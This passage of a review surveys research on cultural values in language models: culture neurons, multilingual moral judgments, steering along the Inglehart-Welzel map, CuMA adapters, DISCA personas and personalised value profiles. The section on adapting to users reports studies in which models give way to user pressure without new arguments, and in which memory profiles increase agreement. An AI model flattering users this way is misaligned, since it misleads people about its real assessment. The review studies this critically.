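### Separating culture from language

People mostly write about a culture in its own language, so a part of the model that seems to respond to Persian culture may only be responding to the Persian language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) try to separate culture from language in individual neurons, the units inside a layer.

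The researchers first ran four models on Wikipedia text in six languages and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. Suppose a neuron is active for 40% of Persian tokens (words or parts of words) and 2% of tokens in each of the other five languages. Dividing each rate by the sum of all six gives shares of 0.8 for Persian and 0.04 for each of the others. The entropy of these shares, −Σ p ln p, is 0.82, compared with 1.79 for a neuron that is equally active in all six languages. The researchers classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons. To find culture neurons, they did the same with texts chosen for their cultural content, such as proverbs, poems, social norms and survey statements about values.

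On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons for the associated language. Most were in the upper layers. Switching off one culture's neurons, by setting their activations to zero, mainly raised perplexity on that culture's texts and hardly affected it on other cultures' texts. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

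The cultural texts differ from Wikipedia in style as well as culture, so some of these neurons may respond to poetry or dialect. Namazifard and Galke's method also couldn't have found neurons shared by all six cultures, because it kept only neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that is equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy. Finding none therefore doesn't support their conclusion that cultural representations are highly specific.

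Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, found neurons shared across cultures by measuring each neuron's effect on answers instead of how often it is active. They estimated this effect by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer rises with that activation. If the activation is 2 and the probability rises by 0.03 per unit of activation, switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about 0.06. They selected neurons that scored high on this measure for questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries, and excluded those that only help with multiple-choice questions or respond to country names.

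The shared neurons made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly in the early and middle layers. This table shows what happened to Gemma 3 12B when the researchers switched them off:

| Test | What it measures | Chance | Intact model | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Everyday facts | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| CulturalBench | Cultural facts | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 |
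| NormAd | Etiquette | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| WorldValuesBench | A country's usual survey answers | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| QNLI | General language understanding | 50.0 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

The BLEnD questions in this test were about education, family and holidays, so the neurons matter beyond the subjects used to find them. They seem to matter for values as well, since the fall on WorldValuesBench, though small in absolute terms, removes about 40% of the model's advantage over chance. This is the best evidence here that knowledge of facts and knowledge of values overlap inside a model. However, the fall was statistically significant in only three of the six models, and the score rose slightly in Phi-4 and Falcon 3. The model also has to predict what people in a country would answer, so the test measures knowledge of their values and not whether the model acts on them.

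Yamamoto and colleagues found neurons for single countries too. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. The pattern was less clear for etiquette, so these neurons may contain less information about norms and values than about facts.

The two teams disagree about where models represent culture and how to find it. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce Namazifard and Galke's result on Gemma 3 12B, a model both teams studied. The neurons they identified with the other team's method had almost no effect on answers to cultural questions. Yamamoto and colleagues object that the method ignores negative activations, which can also carry information, and treats every word of a cultural text as cultural, although many are not. They suspect that the upper-layer neurons respond to wording typical of a culture's texts.

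If that's right, the two results may be compatible, because predicting the next word of a Persian proverb depends on wording, while answering an English question about Iranian schools depends on facts. That wouldn't explain the failed replication, however. Other work doesn't settle the location either. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that early layers contain words that mark an identity and later layers contain richer cultural meaning. Yamamoto and colleagues' test is more relevant for shifting a model's values, because it is based on the model's answers.

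### Moral judgments in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether models act on a culture's values, though they study answers and explanations rather than activations. They asked 13 open models to reason about moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and then give a verdict. One dataset contains judgments people made in each language, so the models' verdicts could be compared with those instead of translated American opinions.

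The models agreed with these judgments far more in some languages than in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On another dataset, from Chinese annotators, they did slightly better in English than in Chinese. Using a community's language therefore doesn't reliably produce that community's judgments.

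The models' explanations were shorter in Hindi, so their low Hindi score may reflect poor reasoning in the language rather than the wrong values for Hindi speakers. Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more with one another, which would make the majority verdict harder to predict.

The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to identify the ethical theories behind Qwen3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in five languages, while duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. An expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi gave similar ratings, but nobody checked the other four languages this way. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so similar explanations don't prove that the internal reasoning is the same.

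The researchers then tested whether a community's values predicted the models' choices. The people who judged the dilemmas had also completed a questionnaire on moral values such as care, fairness and authority. Care didn't significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no value did. The few links in the other three languages followed no obvious pattern. For example, fairness had opposite effects in English and Spanish.

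A case study of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, makes it less likely that a lack of local text is the whole explanation. The researchers searched the training data for phrases that matched the model's answers. The matching web pages were overwhelmingly in the same language as the answer, and for Hindi and Russian, most came from the corresponding region. These matches don't prove that the pages shaped the model's verdicts, but a model can evidently draw on Hindi text from South Asia to write its answer without adopting the moral priorities of Hindi speakers.

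## Can a model's values be shifted towards those of a culture?

Researchers have brought models' answers closer to a country's survey results by steering, training, and averaging the answers of simulated residents. It is harder to show that a model has moved towards that country in particular. Models' default answers tend to be one-sided, so a method that only makes them milder will bring a model closer to many countries' results at once.

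### Steering across the cultural map

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to steer three small models along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. When asked the ten World Values Survey questions behind the map directly, the models often refused or gave answers near the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore turned the questions into 600 two-option dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal situations. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a dilemma about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

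They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities of answering "A" and "B", and randomly assigned the options to letters so that any bias towards one letter would average out. They used half of the dilemmas to build the steering vectors and the other half to test them. They built each vector from pairs of texts, in which the same dilemma was followed by one option or the other. The texts name no country, so the vectors represent the map's axes rather than particular cultures.

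The targets were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. A short prompt told the model only that it was a person born and living in the country. A long prompt listed the country's average answers to the ten survey questions. This table gives each model's average distance from the four countries on the map, along with its accuracy on 1,000 general questions:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
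|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, no intervention | 2.15 | 3.11 | 3.19 |
| Distance, long prompt | 2.04 | 2.70 | 1.99 |
| Distance, long prompt and steering | 1.59 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| General accuracy, no intervention | 58.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| General accuracy, long prompt and steering | 57.5% | 70.0% | 53.6% |

The short prompt had almost no effect, with a statistically significant improvement in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country. The long prompt plus steering worked very well for Qwen but much less well for Llama. For Gemma, the long prompt alone got closer to the values of Denmark and Vietnam than the combination did. Gemma also lost about seven points of general accuracy, which is a large loss for a change in values.

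The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned its strength separately for each country, choosing the strength that brought the model closest to the country's real position on a set of training dilemmas. They did not tune the prompts this way. The researchers also probably read the happiness scale backwards for the long prompts, which describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although both countries usually do well in happiness surveys.

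It's also uncertain how well the dilemmas measure the values behind the survey questions. Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 Vietnamese people. For six of the ten questions, people's survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the matching dilemmas. For one of the six, trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30), which seems to mean that people who reported more trust in the survey chose the trusting option less often.

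### When one value drags another along

Steering along one axis of the map also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it with a ratio:

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|.

If a vector meant to make a model more secular moves it 0.5 units in that direction and 0.4 units towards self-expression, E is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A perfectly precise vector would have an E of 0. With steering alone, E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the long prompt reduced it to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. Dilemmas about work remained highly entangled in all three models.

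The entanglement of the two axes in the models might be a fault in the method, or the models might have learned something true about people. Across real countries, positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, so more secular countries tend to value self-expression more. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models' entanglement reflects this correlation.

The numbers support them only in part. If the two axes vary about equally between countries, a country one unit more secular than average will be about 0.47 units further towards self-expression on average. Steering alone produced a shift of 0.72 to 0.81 units, so the link is stronger in the models than between countries. The ratio also ignores direction, so a vector that made a model more secular but pushed it towards survival values would get the same score, even though it would reverse the human pattern.

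Even if a model reproduced the human correlation accurately, the coupling between the axes would cause problems. A correlation of 0.474 means that one axis explains only about 22% of the variation in the other (0.474² ≈ 0.22), so many countries depart from the trend. Guessing that a secular population also values self-expression is reasonable for a country nobody has surveyed, but when survey data show a country's position, the coupling only makes it harder to shift the model there.

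Suppose the target country is one unit more traditional than the model and no different on the other axis. If the ratio of unintended to intended movement is 0.8, the best single push moves the model 0.61 units towards traditional values and 0.49 units along the other axis, which leaves it 0.62 units from the target. In principle, a second vector could cancel the unintended movement. But if its ratio is also 0.8 and the effects add up, the two pushes must be about 2.8 and 2.2 times as strong as a single push that moves the model one unit along the intended axis. Pushes this strong may not work, because raising the steering strength beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 hardly moved the models any further.

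For example, combining a long prompt with steering moved Gemma towards Denmark on the traditional-secular axis but away from it on the other axis, in all three types of dilemma. India, Mexico and Vietnam were less of a problem, perhaps because they lie roughly in the direction the vectors already pushed.

### Looking for cleaner directions

Entanglement may arise because each number in a model's activations contributes to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero and each intended to represent a single concept. *YaPO*, a method from Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), learns a steering vector in this longer form, then converts the result back into ordinary activations. It trains the vector on pairs of answers, so that adding it should make the preferred answer more likely and subtracting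 it should make the other more likely.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B with questions about norms and practices in 15 cultural settings across five languages. Many of these settings share a language, as Morocco and Egypt do, so the model can't identify the culture from the language alone. Some questions named the country, while in others the model had to infer it. The table compares four kinds of steering vector. A language model scored the free-text answers out of ten.

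| Method | Multiple choice, Portuguese | Multiple choice, Arabic | Free text, Portuguese | Free text, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.1% | 19.3% | 5.49 | 3.00 |
| Average vector | 41.0% | 20.0% | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Average vector, sparse | 39.4% | 22.7% | 5.45 | 2.93 |
| Learned vector | 28.9% | 22.5% | 5.87 | 3.10 |
| Learned vector, sparse (YaPO) | 41.7% | 25.0% | 5.62 | 3.27 |

YaPO performed best overall and left the model's general knowledge nearly unchanged, but its advantage depends on the test. The plain average vector did almost as well on the Portuguese multiple-choice questions, but it ruined the model's free text. As with the steering vectors for refusal and sycophancy described earlier, multiple-choice results did not reliably predict what the model would write.

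The evidence that sparse vectors separate similar cultures is weak. Most of the improvement on the Arabic multiple-choice questions came from Egypt, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 50.2%. For Morocco it rose only from 11.6% to 13.6%, below the 19.5% reached with the sparse average vector. Bounhar and colleagues also didn't measure whether steering towards one culture or value shifts others, so their results don't show that sparse vectors reduce entanglement. Gemini generated the answers that counted as correct, and the researchers then filtered them. A higher score may therefore mean that the small model's answers about Egypt became more like Gemini's.

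Steering had even less effect on a much larger model. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 72B with language vectors to try to bring out knowledge of the places where people speak those languages. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 percentage points in any region and fell in some. Language was a crude substitute for culture, since several Spanish-speaking countries had to share one vector, and the test covered everyday facts rather than values. Still, when a capable model already has the country as context, such a vector may bring out little further knowledge.

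### Separate weights for conflicting groups

Training changes a model more thoroughly than steering, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that training one set of weights on conflicting values produces a bland compromise, which they call mean collapse. Suppose half of a population rates the acceptability of divorce 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8. A model that must give one number and is penalized by squared error does best by answering 5. Its average penalty is 9, compared with 18 for answering 2 or 8, but nobody in the population holds that view. During training, examples from one group change the weights in one direction and examples from the other change them back.

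The proof assumes that the model's output has a single peak. But a language model can give the answers "2" and "8" a probability of 50% each, and it can answer differently when the prompt describes a different person. Mean collapse is therefore a risk of training, but it isn't mathematically inevitable.

The proof also assumes that differences between groups are much larger than differences within them. For most values, the surveys covered earlier found the reverse. Even if country explains 12% of the variance in a value, the top of the usual range, the averages of two equally large countries are only about 0.74 standard deviations apart. Profiles that add age and religion may separate people more, but probably not enough to satisfy the assumption.

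The method itself doesn't depend on the proof. CuMA, short for Cultural Mixture of Adapters, leaves the model's original weights fixed and adds eight adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. It works in these steps:

- It turns a person's demographic profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and an embedding model turns the sentence into numbers.
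- A small component called a router combines these numbers with the model's activations for the question and gives each adapter a score.
- The two adapters with the highest scores process the question, with weights that depend on their scores. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

During training, each example changes only the router and the adapters that processed it. Groups with similar values can therefore share adapters, while groups with opposite values can use different ones so that their examples stop undoing each other's changes.

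The main test was to predict people's WVS answers from their demographic profiles. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the distance compares the model's probabilities with the human distribution of answers:

| Method | Correct answers | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.4% | 0.397 |
| Prompt describing the person | 37.1% | 0.311 |
| One adapter for everyone | 34.3% | 0.254 |
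| Retraining all the weights | 45.3% | 0.221 |
| Several adapters, chosen by the question (HydraLoRA) | 46.5% | 0.235 |
| CuMA | 50.5% | 0.187 |

CuMA also did best with Qwen3 8B, at 50.6% accuracy. Removing the demographic information from the router but leaving it in the prompt lowered accuracy to 47.1%. Leaving it in the router but replacing the prompt with a generic one lowered accuracy to 44.3%. So demographic information helped in both places, but it helped more in the prompt.

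The most encouraging result is that CuMA's accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 48.1% on demographic profiles left out of the training data, while HydraLoRA's fell from 45.4% to 36.2%. CuMA's router seems to send an unfamiliar profile to adapters trained on similar people. But a new profile may come from a country in the training data, so this doesn't necessarily show that CuMA works for cultures missing from that data.

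The router also grouped 65 countries in ways that resemble the cultural map. For example, African and Islamic countries were close together. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the router learned the structure of cultural values. But the embedding model may already have placed the descriptions of these countries near each other, in which case the router had less to learn.

CuMA still gets about half of people's answers wrong, as expected of a method that uses only demographics. If Ana and Chloe are the same age and share a country and religion, it will treat them identically.

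### A panel of simulated residents

Both steering and adapters require access to a model's internals. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, by Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), describes DISCA, a method that needs only the scores a model gives to each answer option. For each country, DISCA runs the model with four prompts based on WVS data. Three describe a young, a middle-aged and an older resident, and the fourth describes the country as a whole. DISCA then moves the model's answer towards the average of the four answers.

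The name stands for Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment, and the idea is to make a smaller correction when the four personas disagree. If each persona's answer is the country's true preference plus independent noise, the ideal fraction of the correction to apply is

γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N),

where Δ is the correction the model really needs, τ² is the variance of the noise and N is the number of personas. With Δ = 1 and four personas, a variance of 1 gives γ = 0.8, and a variance of 4 gives γ = 0.5. Nobody knows Δ in practice, so DISCA uses a rough substitute. It searches twice for a refinement of the average that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of the refinement when the two searches disagree.

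The researchers tested DISCA on dilemmas from the Moral Machine in 20 countries. For six attributes, such as age and the number of lives, they measured the distance between the model's preferences and those of people in each country. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the average distance was 0.454 without intervention and 0.452 with a prompt describing the country's values. Activation steering reduced it to 0.430, a set of six simpler personas to 0.364, and DISCA to 0.346.

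Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that steering did poorly because it pushes every dilemma in one fixed direction, while the six preferences need different corrections. For instance, a model might need to give more weight to numbers and less to age. This is the entanglement problem with six axes instead of two. But they used one layer and one strength for every country, whereas Dang and colleagues used four layers and tuned the strength for each country. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that a better search for directions might have improved their result, so it is weak evidence against steering in general.

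The researchers also ran DISCA without the refinement it is named after, which slightly improved the average result on all seven models they tested. Most of DISCA's benefit came from averaging the personas and from a running average of the method's earlier decisions for the same country.

More importantly, the correction was barely specific to the country. When the researchers gave DISCA the profile of a random other country, the average distance rose from 0.356 to 0.357 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.395 to 0.412 for Qwen2.5 14B. Each country's own profile did better than the random one in just 11 or 12 of the 20 countries. DISCA's answers were also no closer to the right country's preferences than to those of countries assigned at random. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something the countries have in common, and Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that their distance measure rewards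 less extreme answers.

This also raises a doubt about the steering results on the cultural map. India, Mexico and Vietnam all lie far from the models' defaults, so any strong push in their general direction will reduce the distance to all three. A useful test would be whether the model tuned for India ends up closer to India than the one tuned for Vietnam does.

Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a shift in a model's answers as evidence of accuracy. They recommend including questions on which the groups hardly differ, because a model that gives different answers for each group on those questions is exaggerating the gap between them. A model can also make the opposite error, giving answers fairly close to every country's while making the countries seem more alike than they are.

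### Matching the whole range of answers

A single average answer can't represent a country where people disagree, so some researchers train models to reproduce the full distribution of answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to do this using 1,506 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. One question was how much priority the government should give to spending more on education. Among respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said the government shouldn't do it.

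Training towards only the most popular answer would teach the model to say "top priority" every time. Jo instead used a penalty that counts every option in proportion to its popularity:

L = −Σ P(v) log Q(v),

where P(v) is the share of people who chose option v and Q(v) is the probability the model gives it. This penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares.

The average distance between the model's distribution and the human one was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new questions, so the improvement carried over almost completely.

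Some of this improvement was possible without learning what Americans think. Jo also adjusted the original model's temperature, which controls how spread out its answers are without changing which option is most likely. Using a single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, which was more than half of the improvement from training. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. The original model's answers evidently misrepresented how much people disagree as well as what they prefer.

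Training on one topic usually helped with others. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions after training on questions about politics or COVID. Jo attributes this to the links between people's opinions on these subjects. That's plausible, but a model trained on any topic could also have learned to spread out its answers, which would help on every other topic. Comparing these models with one whose temperature had been adjusted would distinguish between the two explanations.

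The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinions became less accurate on almost all the general-knowledge subjects Jo plotted. Another version, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became more accurate on general knowledge but often left stories unfinished, and it told a joke without the punchline.

All the survey data came from the United States, so the study can't show whether a model that has learned how Americans disagree could predict anything about how Indians do. Wu and Bodhwani stress that generalizing to new questions and generalizing to new groups are different tests. Jo's result concerns new questions, while CuMA's result on unseen profiles concerns new groups. A developer who wanted to serve a country with little survey data would need a model that passes both tests.

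### Errors that a national average hides

A model can match a country perfectly and be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equally large groups, mentioned in the first section, works out like this:

| | People in favour | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Whole country | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

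If the groups are young and old people, and the question is whether children should obey their parents, a chatbot with these errors would give each generation the other's view. Any test that used only the national figure would still give it a perfect score. Training on the full national distribution wouldn't fix this, because that distribution is also 50–50.

The example is hypothetical, but similar cancellations occur in practice. When Dang and colleagues steered Qwen along the survival and self-expression axis, its answers moved 0.15 units towards self-expression in dilemmas about work and 0.22 units towards survival in legal ones. The overall shift was almost exactly zero, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the vector had no effect.

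DISCA's average over personas has the same weakness. According to the method's internal score, the compromise for the whole country left at least one of the four personas worse off in 51.4% of dilemmas with Qwen2.5 7B and 53.3% with Qwen2.5 14B. The personas are synthetic, so these figures don't measure harm to real groups.

A model's predictions can leave out a small minority even when the overall error is small. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total error is only 10 percentage points, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses.

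Researchers can check a model against each group separately, but dividing a survey into many groups leaves too few people in each to detect smaller errors. A typical WVS sample has around 1,200 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points for an evenly divided question. If researchers split the sample into 30 equal groups by age, gender and region, each group has 40 people and the margin grows to about 15 points. They could still detect a model that swapped the answers of two groups 60 points apart, but not one that was 10 points out for each group.

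## Should a model adapt to the values of its user?

The usual argument for adapting a model to its user's values has three premises: people are entitled to live by their own values, advice is worse when it assumes values the person doesn't hold, and a model that gives everyone the same advice imposes its developers' choices on them. These premises are plausible, but they don't quite justify building a model that infers its users' values without telling them.

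### The case for adapting

OpenAI appeals to autonomy in explaining its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that models should follow the instructions of developers and users within set limits, even when some people dislike the result. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without having to justify the business.

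That example stretches the premise, because a right to live by one's own values covers smoking more clearly than selling cigarettes to other people. By itself, the premise supports adapting advice about the user's own life.

The claim about bad advice applies to the residency dilemma described earlier, in which a model told someone who prized achievement to stay at home. It applies much less well to questions with a factual answer, since the right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on how much the patient values tradition. There is also little evidence that people are better off when advice is fitted to their values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether advice matched a profile, but not whether it helped anyone.

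A model that applies the same values for every user reflects its makers' choices. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned requires specifying for whom, because developers, users and the people affected often want different things. Some of a model's defaults may also protect the company that makes it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed shielding OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

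A personalised model also reflects its makers' choices, including the 19 values on the questionnaire, the rule for which of them count as relevant, and how far the model may move from its defaults. If the concern is that these choices are hidden, letting users see and change the settings addresses it better than personalisation does.

A model can also respect people's values without building a profile of them. It can ask the user what matters most, or explain which option each priority would favour. Inferring values from past choices saves the user this effort, but a few choices give only a rough estimate. The argument from autonomy is therefore much stronger for values that users state than for values that a model infers.

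### Does a fitted model just agree?

Many people worry that a model adapted to its user will be sycophantic, meaning that it will agree with the user at the expense of truth or balance. In principle, adapting to a user's values is different from flattering the user. Suppose Ana dislikes owing anything to people who give her presents, but says she wants to accept an expensive watch from a supplier. A sycophantic model would approve, but a model that has learned her values should object because the plan conflicts with her own priorities.

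Most of the methods learn from the answers people pick, which is a problem because people like to be agreed with. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites research in which both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred well-written agreement to a correct objection. It also cites a proof that training amplifies this preference if agreeing answers score higher on average.

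A simplified case shows how personalisation could make flattery better or worse. RLHF usually limits how far a model may drift from its original behaviour. If all agreeing answers get one score and all disagreeing answers another, the best the model can do under that limit is to multiply its odds of agreeing by exp(g/β), where g is the gap between the two scores and β is the strength of the limit. Suppose that β is 1 and the original model agrees half the time. With invented gaps, the results are:

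| Reward model | Gap in favour of agreeing | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over everyone | 0.4 | 60% |
| Fitted to a user who loves agreement | 1.5 | 82% |
| Fitted to a user who wants to be challenged | −1.0 | 27% |

So a personal reward model gives the most flattery to whoever enjoys it most, who may also be the person it harms most.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models respond to pressure. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user asks for guidance and makes a claim that involves values. After the model's first answer, the user insists on a stronger version of the claim without new evidence or argument. A third of the claims were broadly correct, a third contested and a third broadly incorrect. Three outside coders rated Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in all 198 conversations and GPT-4o's answers in 100.

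| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second answers that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions that gave way to pressure alone | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Revisions made for a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |

Moving towards the user was sometimes reasonable, since some users were right. But Claude moved in about 145 of the 198 conversations, and only 66 contained a broadly correct claim. It must therefore have moved in at least about 79 of the other 132, or 60%.

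The figures for reasons are harder to use. The users never gave a new reason, so the model could revise for one only by thinking of it unprompted. The coders also had to count unclear cases as giving way, which makes the models look worse. (The paper describes this bias as running in the opposite direction.)

More seriously, the study's overall score is inconsistent with its other figures. An answer can score above zero only if it acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses, and only 11.6% of Claude's second answers did. Claude's average score therefore can't exceed 0.116, but the study reports 0.21. The simple rates in the table are safer to rely on.

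Both models resisted best when the claim was about checkable facts, and gave way most on interpersonal and professional questions, which no fact could settle. This matters for personal values because a developer would want a value profile for the second kind of question.

But none of the users in this study had a profile. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested the effect of giving models a memory profile of the user. These profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also agreed more after reading invented conversations unrelated to the user, so knowledge of the user can't be the only cause.

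The best reply to the objection is that developers can test for the difference. They could give a model a user's profile and a request that conflicts with it, such as the one about Ana's watch, and check which one the model follows. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's dilemmas can't test this, because they end with an open question and the user never says what they want to hear.

Agreement can also hide a difference in representation. Vishwarupe and colleagues, drawing on Wittgenstein, point out that a user and a model may use the word "fairness" for different things. If Chloe says that refusing an elder's gift is disrespectful and the model simply agrees, she won't find out that it groups the gift with the bribe, so she'll have no reason to correct it.

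### Choices are not always endorsed values

Suppose Chloe always picks the most deferential draft because her manager punishes frankness. A reward model will learn that she likes deference. She may wish she could be franker, in which case a well-fitted model will help her keep doing something she regrets.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of what a value means. A ranking can record that someone prefers one act to another, but not that they think the other is cruel. People may also have values they can't put on one scale, such as a career and caring for a parent, and a model that gives each a score will treat them as exchangeable. And a theory that requires people to satisfy their preferences consistently doesn't rule out preferences for terrible things.

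"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than its user's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Human professions work somewhat like this. A lawyer, for example, pursues the client's aims but isn't allowed to forge evidence.

This is a good argument against treating a profile as the final target, but not against using one, since a lawyer who ignored what the client cared about would be a bad lawyer. But a developer should treat measured values as a guess that the user can correct. Some evidence supports this, as several people in Blair and colleagues' study changed their definition of respect during a short conversation. Values also change over the years, so even an accurate profile will go out of date.

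A model could try to work out what the user would want after more thought, but it then risks replacing the user's judgment with its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the version of 29 October 2026 in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage also rejects aiming for immediate approval, because a model that does so is not much help when it matters most. The model should raise relevant information or overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user. For instance, if someone wants to send an angry email, it can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind.

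This seems right for the email. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. One difficulty is deciding which considerations to raise. If the model chooses them by its defaults, it brings its makers' values back in, but if it relies on the user's profile, it may confirm a mistaken picture of the user. The least bad option may be to make the choice openly, for example by reminding Chloe that she once ranked honesty above conformity and asking whether that still holds.

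### Hearing only one's own outlook

Even a user who endorses every value in their profile might lose something by never meeting another view. In the city whose residents disagree about car-free streets, a model could repeat each resident's own opinion back to them. Its answers would match the distribution of opinions in the city, so it would pass a test of distributional pluralism perfectly, yet no resident would hear a view they didn't already hold. Vishwarupe and colleagues make this point about sycophancy, but it applies just as well to a model that has learned each resident's actual values.

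In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had people look up controversial topics with either a chatbot or conventional web search. Those who used a chatbot asked more questions that favoured their existing opinions, and a chatbot that shared those opinions made the bias worse. The researchers gave the chatbot its opinions directly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over months of use if a chatbot adapted to a learned profile of its user.

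Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a small piece of evidence on the other side. People who rated the advice saw slightly more of the selected values when the model had the targeted prompt, while their ratings of the other values relevant to the dilemma barely changed (3.99 without the prompt and 4.00 with it). The model therefore seems to have put more weight on the user's priorities without dropping the rest, though a method strong enough for users to notice might well drop them.

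This suggests a compromise in which the model uses the profile to weigh considerations but not to decide which ones to mention. In the residency dilemma, the model could recommend that the user accept, while fairly describing what the neighbours would lose. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly want models to acknowledge that a view is one among several and to point out where it conflicts with others.

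Developers who optimise a model to match the user's profile may end up training it not to argue for values the user ranks low. On Poole and Jahanbakhsh's alignment score, for example, an answer that argues at length for such a value will tend to do worse, even if the user would have wanted to hear the argument.

### What a value profile reveals

A list of someone's values can reveal things they didn't mean to share. Schwartz's questionnaire asks about following religious customs, so a high score for tradition suggests that a person is religious. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier that could usually identify a person's country from their survey answers, and a similar program could presumably predict someone's politics fairly well.

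EU law restricts the use of this kind of information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs or political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers data that reveal such things indirectly. The case concerned declarations of interests that a Lithuanian authority published online, in which a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that it doesn't matter whether the inference is correct or whether the company was trying to make it.

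On this reading, a company would probably need explicit consent to keep a profile from which somebody could infer a user's religion, even if the company never inferred it. It is less clear whether the law treats a list of unnamed weights the same way, since the numbers mean little without the model that produced them.

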